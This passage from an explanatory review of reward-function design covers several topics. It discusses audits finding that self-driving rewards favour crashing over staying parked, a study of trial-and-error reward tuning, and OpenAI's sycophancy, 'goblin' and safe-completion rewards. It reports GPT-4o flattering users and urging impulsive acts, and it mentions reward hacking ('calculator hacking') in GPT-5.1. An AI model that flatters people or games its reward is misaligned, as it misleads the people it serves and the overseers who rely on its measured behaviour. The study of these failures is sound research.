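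No theorem guarantees the result of averaging two models' parameters, although one does for choosing between the models by coin toss. Averaging worked for models with 32 billion parameters in three settings, including one where the model acted as an agent in a terminal. For models with 7 billion parameters, it worked over a narrower range of α.

Although the solve rate stayed level, the set of problems the models solved also changed greatly with α. Across the values of α that Zheng and colleagues tested, 24% of the hard problems were solvable at every value, 28% at none and 47% at only some. No single value was best for every problem, and drawing answers from five models with different values of α solved more problems than drawing the same number from the best one. The gain was 3.3% with 250 answers per problem, although the researchers had picked the five models using the same problems.

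## Audits, practitioner studies and reports from deployed systems

Most of the rewards described so far came from researchers studying rewards, but many more come from people who want a car to drive or a chatbot to be useful. In 2021, Knox and colleagues audited some of these rewards for self-driving cars. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten closely.

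Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that ended an episode. For the other nine, the auditors had to write to the authors. These details affect the trade-off as much as the weights do, since a fixed penalty per step adds up to a larger penalty per second when the steps are shorter.

### A crash or a parked car

The simplest check in the audit compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked, so a sensible reward function should give that outcome the higher return.

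Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards. In the tenth paper's task, a collision seemed to be impossible. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return, though one of those seven was for a racing video game, where that is more forgivable. The table shows five of the nine.

| Task | Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
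|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| City streets | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City streets, with a separate motion planner | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |

The first three rewards have the same collision penalty, but only the first gives a higher return to a parked car than to one that crashes. On the roundabout, a car driving at the most highly rewarded speed receives 49 points a second, so the collision penalty cancels the reward from only about a fifth of a second of driving. The penalty would have to exceed 660 for staying parked to score higher than crashing.

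The problem in the last row comes mostly from the penalty for standing still. At every step, the reward subtracts the gap between the car's speed and its target speed, so a parked car loses thousands of points. Even if the collision penalty were raised from 50 to 3,000, crashing would still score higher than staying parked.

All of these returns are estimates, because Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and trip lengths. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Most of the gaps are too wide for other reasonable assumptions to close.

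The check also doesn't directly measure how the trained cars drove. All nine rewards give the highest return for completing the trip, so a car that can arrive safely still has a reason to do so. A weak collision penalty matters when arriving faster, or arriving at all, involves some risk.

### From returns to kilometres per collision

A reward can pass this check and still accept a great deal of risk. To measure how much, suppose a car completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Its expected return is

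p × G(complete) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return of each outcome. Setting this equal to the return for staying parked and solving for p gives the indifference point:

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(complete) − G(crash))

Above this success rate, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked. At exactly this rate, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash adds another half. The distance driven per collision is therefore

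(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The intersection reward is a simple example with three terms: −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume a trip of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, and a time limit of 20 seconds.

- Complete the trip (20 steps): −0.2 + 1 = 0.8
- Crash halfway (10 steps): −0.1 − 10 = −10.1
- Stay parked (100 steps): −1

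The indifference point is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. This is roughly five completed trips per crash, or a distance of (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 km. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked for any car that travels more than about 110 metres per collision.

The only other reward to pass the first check was for driving through crowds. It multiplies the collision penalty by the square of the car's speed plus a half, and its figure is 1.02 km. (The appendix prints the return for a crash as −515.71, but the terms listed there add up to about −2,342, which is the value that leads to 1.02 km.)

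Knox and colleagues compared these distances with crash rates for American drivers. They multiplied the rate for 16- and 17-year-olds by 37 to estimate the rate for drivers of that age who are over the legal alcohol limit. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers would be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards.

This implies that the drunk teenagers drive about 2,000 km per collision. The collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 to hold a car at the intersection to the same standard.

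The comparison is rough because the human figures include only collisions reported to the police, and a kilometre made up entirely of intersections is more dangerous than an ordinary kilometre. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of several thousandfold.

The indifference point can also move without any change to the weights. In the intersection paper, the time limit was 60 seconds instead of 20 when the car's view was blocked, so a parked car lost 3 points instead of 1. A car that drives can then crash more often and still score as well as one that stays parked. If a successful crossing still takes 4 seconds, the acceptable distance per collision falls from 110 metres to about 50.

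### Penalties that stop the car from moving

A practical objection to large collision penalties is that they can stop a car from learning to drive. An untrained car crashes all the time, so if the penalty is very large, it may correctly learn that its best option is to stay parked, and then it gets no more practice.

Under the intersection reward, a collision penalty can easily make staying parked score higher than driving. Suppose a beginner crashes on half its trips. With a penalty of 10, driving earns an average of −4.65, compared with −1 for staying parked. Driving scores higher only if the penalty is below 2.7. With a penalty of 180,000, the car would have to crash on fewer than about one trip in 100,000 for driving to score higher.

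Knox and colleagues reply that how large a penalty a learner can learn under depends on how well it already drives, but the definition of good driving should not depend on the learner's skill. They would set the true penalty to reflect acceptable real-world risk and help the learner in other ways, such as starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or beginning training with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The temporary weights then don't affect which policy is best at the end.

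This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it in the audit and list a practical demonstration as future work. A car trained this way might learn risky behaviour early on that is hard to unlearn.

The multiplicative driving reward in *CaRL*, described earlier, gives an untrained agent a reason to move because a parked car scores zero. But it also fails the parked-car check, because a car that obeys every rule until it crashes halfway scores 49 points (50 for progress, minus 1 for the collision), which is more than the parked car gets.

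### How the weights got there

Eight of the teams behind the ten papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably.

This helps explain how a reward that favours crashing could be published. The designers were watching how the car drove, and if it drove well in their simulator, nothing prompted them to compare the returns of outcomes it seldom produced. Hand-tuned weights, like those found by an automated search, may also suit only the learner used to tune them. Comparing that learner with a rival algorithm on the same reward may then favour the designers' own method.

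Shaping terms make the problem worse. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded rules of thumb such as staying in the middle of the lane, overtaking or keeping the steering wheel straight. Eight of the ten papers that the audit studied closely did this, and none of the eight explicitly separated these hints from the real goal. The researchers who designed the racing-game reward did notice that their car failed to take the best line through bends, partly because it was rewarded for staying in the centre of the track.

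Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found much the same habits in a later review, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*. They report that most of the papers they reviewed added the reward terms together, and cite 13 examples of this and nine papers that tuned explicit weights by hand. Nine papers left out comfort. None of the rewards adapted to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road.

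The review's criticism that plain addition gives safety the same weight as progress is misleading, because the terms themselves contain weights, which are harder to see and compare there. In the intersection reward, one of the review's 13 examples, the penalty for a collision is 1,000 times the penalty for a time step.

The two surveys are not independent, because they cover several of the same papers, including those on intersections and roundabouts. Abouelazm and colleagues found no established framework for validating a driving reward apart from the manual checks in the 2021 audit, and they doubt that anyone could apply all of those checks to realistic traffic.

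Some flaws in a reward function remain however well its weights are chosen. Many reward functions for driving give credit for the share of the route that the car covers. Knox and colleagues point out that a taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway gets the same progress score as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. They would much prefer the second taxi, but no weight on progress can distinguish the two.

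### Thirty designers and a hungry agent

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how trial and error affects reward functions. It began with a survey of 24 experienced reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward this way.

Their experiments used a game called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. It can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst states, and the agent receives the matching reward at every step.

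Booth and colleagues first ran an experiment without human designers. They trained a simple learning algorithm on 5,196 versions of this reward, ten times each, and ranked the versions by how well the agents scored. Then they changed either the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (identical rankings would give 1). With one version, agents scored at least four times as high at a discount factor of 0.8 as at 0.99.

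They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. This fits the earlier result for the simulated walker, whose best weight on effort differed about 30-fold between two algorithms. Some of the changes in ranking may be noise, since chance can easily change the order of rewards that work about equally well. But 1,000 further training runs confirmed that the largest differences between discount factors were real.

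The human study had 30 participants from four American research universities: 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. All had used reinforcement learning in research, studied its methods or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used a four-by-four one.

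The easiest correct answer was to reward the agent only for not being hungry, and all the available algorithms could learn from that reward. But 97% of participants added hints, such as a reward for not being thirsty. When the food and water were close together, 25 of the 30 final rewards were still correct, meaning that the best policy under the reward also achieved the best possible real score. When the food and water were as far apart as possible, only 14 were correct.

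The most common cause was failing to consider how the rewards would add up over 200 steps. Most participants ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for ever, even though the ranking looks reasonable.

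Rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. An agent at the food can eat for about ten steps, earning 1 point per step, before it becomes thirsty. It then loses about 9 points walking back to the water, which nearly cancels the gain. An agent that stays beside the water earns 0.3 points on most steps and can drink as soon as it gets thirsty.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants (15 of 22) overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. The 22 are those who tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. One of them abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 over 5,000 training games with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

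The test for overfitting was fairly loose. Participants counted as overfitting if they had tried and rejected a reward that beat their final choice by 20,000 points, or four extra steps without hunger per game, with any one of three standard algorithms. The test also didn't include the algorithm each participant had used, so it can't distinguish a reward that suited only that algorithm from a poor choice. The computer experiments are stronger evidence that overfitting happens.

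We can't tell from this study how often professional teams make these mistakes, because the participants were mostly students with an hour to spend on one small game. The game also had an agreed score, which driving doesn't have. The results are still worrying because the task was so easy. Trained people could have copied the score into the reward, but about half wrote a reward that failed in the hardest layout.

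Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help a particular algorithm learn it. Designers can then tune the second freely and still judge every agent by the first.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

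OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the choice and relative weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves. An April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

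A new term can do this even if nobody lowers the weight on the old one. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the honest answer wins. Once the feedback has more than half the weight of the primary signal, the flattering answer wins. (These numbers are invented.)

OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The automated test results looked good, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and no test measured sycophancy.

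The trial with users was a particularly weak safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, on which a model trained to earn a thumbs-up was likely to do well. In effect, the outer objective shared a flaw with the reward, so the trial failed to catch the behaviour it should have caught.

In a shorter statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That requires a new measurement as well as a new weight, since a click straight after an answer may be weak evidence of whether the advice turned out well. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch.

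This is probably the best-known case of a reward mixture going wrong in a released product, but it is weak evidence about weights. OpenAI did not publish the weights from before or after the update, or say how it put the signals on a common scale. Scaling alone can change the balance, as the comparison of GRPO and GDPO showed. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. To separate their effects, OpenAI would need to train several versions that each leave out one change, and it reported no such experiment in its account.

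### A reward that spread beyond its setting

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to one component of the reward. This component rewarded answers that matched the style of Nerdy, a personality ChatGPT users could choose, which was meant to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the component tended to give higher scores to the answers containing either word.

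The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was nearly 80 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, so its weight was effectively zero elsewhere. But during training, mentions of creatures rose by almost the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins and gremlins among the model-written answers it used to train GPT-5.5, which may have reinforced the habit.

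This makes the effect of a reward component hard to reverse. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But training of GPT-5.5 had already begun, and that model mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction about goblins to Codex, its programming tool.

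The investigation is more convincing than the one into sycophancy because it compared answers to the same tasks and identified a specific signal. However, OpenAI does not give the weight on the Nerdy reward or report training a model without that reward, so outsiders cannot tell whether a smaller weight would have prevented the problem. The fault seems to lie mainly in the measurement, which counted a few favourite words as playfulness, so a lower weight might only have slowed their spread.

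Developers can look for such side effects before a release by testing a model on realistic conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted various kinds of misbehaviour. They conclude that this method would have revealed "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1, before the model was released.

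Finding a behaviour is easier than predicting how common it will be. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Counts like these also can't show which part of the reward caused a behaviour.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

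OpenAI has published the formula for one of its rewards. Its earlier models learned either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This worked badly for questions that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, such as how to ignite a firework from a distance. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement that OpenAI used for GPT-5. One grading model scores an answer's helpfulness h from 0 to 1, another scores its safety s from 0 to 1, and the reward is

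r = h × s

A score of zero on either factor makes the product zero, as in the driving reward that multiplies progress by compliance. The table compares the product with a weighted sum that gives each score a weight of 0.5, for four answers to the firework question. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
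| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Guidance with some borderline details | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

At these weights, the two methods rank the answers in the same order. But if the weight on helpfulness rose above about 0.71, the sum would rank the full details above the general guidance, which the product doesn't do at any weight.

The product also gives a bare refusal the same reward as the most dangerous answer. The helpfulness grader is therefore designed to give credit for indirect help, such as explaining the refusal and suggesting a safer alternative, so that a good refusal earns a higher reward than a harmful answer.

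Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the safety rules, but the formula is less strict. In the last row of the table, a slightly unsafe answer scores higher than a completely safe one because it is more helpful. Squaring the safety score would reverse the order (0.58 against 0.6), as would a grader that scored borderline details lower. The formula has no visible weights, but the grading scale also sets the trade-off, so someone still has to decide how much a minor violation should lower the score.

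To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with the old safety training and one with the new. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT and had an AI model grade the answers. The new version was safer on prompts with an unclear purpose and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. On malicious prompts, the helpfulness of its safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

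Part of that gain comes from the scale. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2 and a useful alternative scores 3, so replacing refusals with explanations raises the score almost by definition. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, provide a second check. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they judged 90% of the new version's answers safe and 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%.

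This comparison is much cleaner than those in the sycophancy and goblin accounts, but it does not isolate the effect of the multiplication. The new version also learned from different example answers, which taught it to offer partial help as well as to comply or refuse. No third version combined the new examples and graders with a weighted sum, so the gains could come from the examples, from grading the answer instead of the user's intent, or from the multiplication.

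Yuan and colleagues also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5, and found larger improvements. GPT-5's answers were safe 9 percentage points more often than o3's on prompts with an unclear purpose and 10 points more often on malicious ones. Among unsafe answers to questions about biological risks, the AI grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's answers and 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 also had a different architecture, different training data and greater overall ability, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward.
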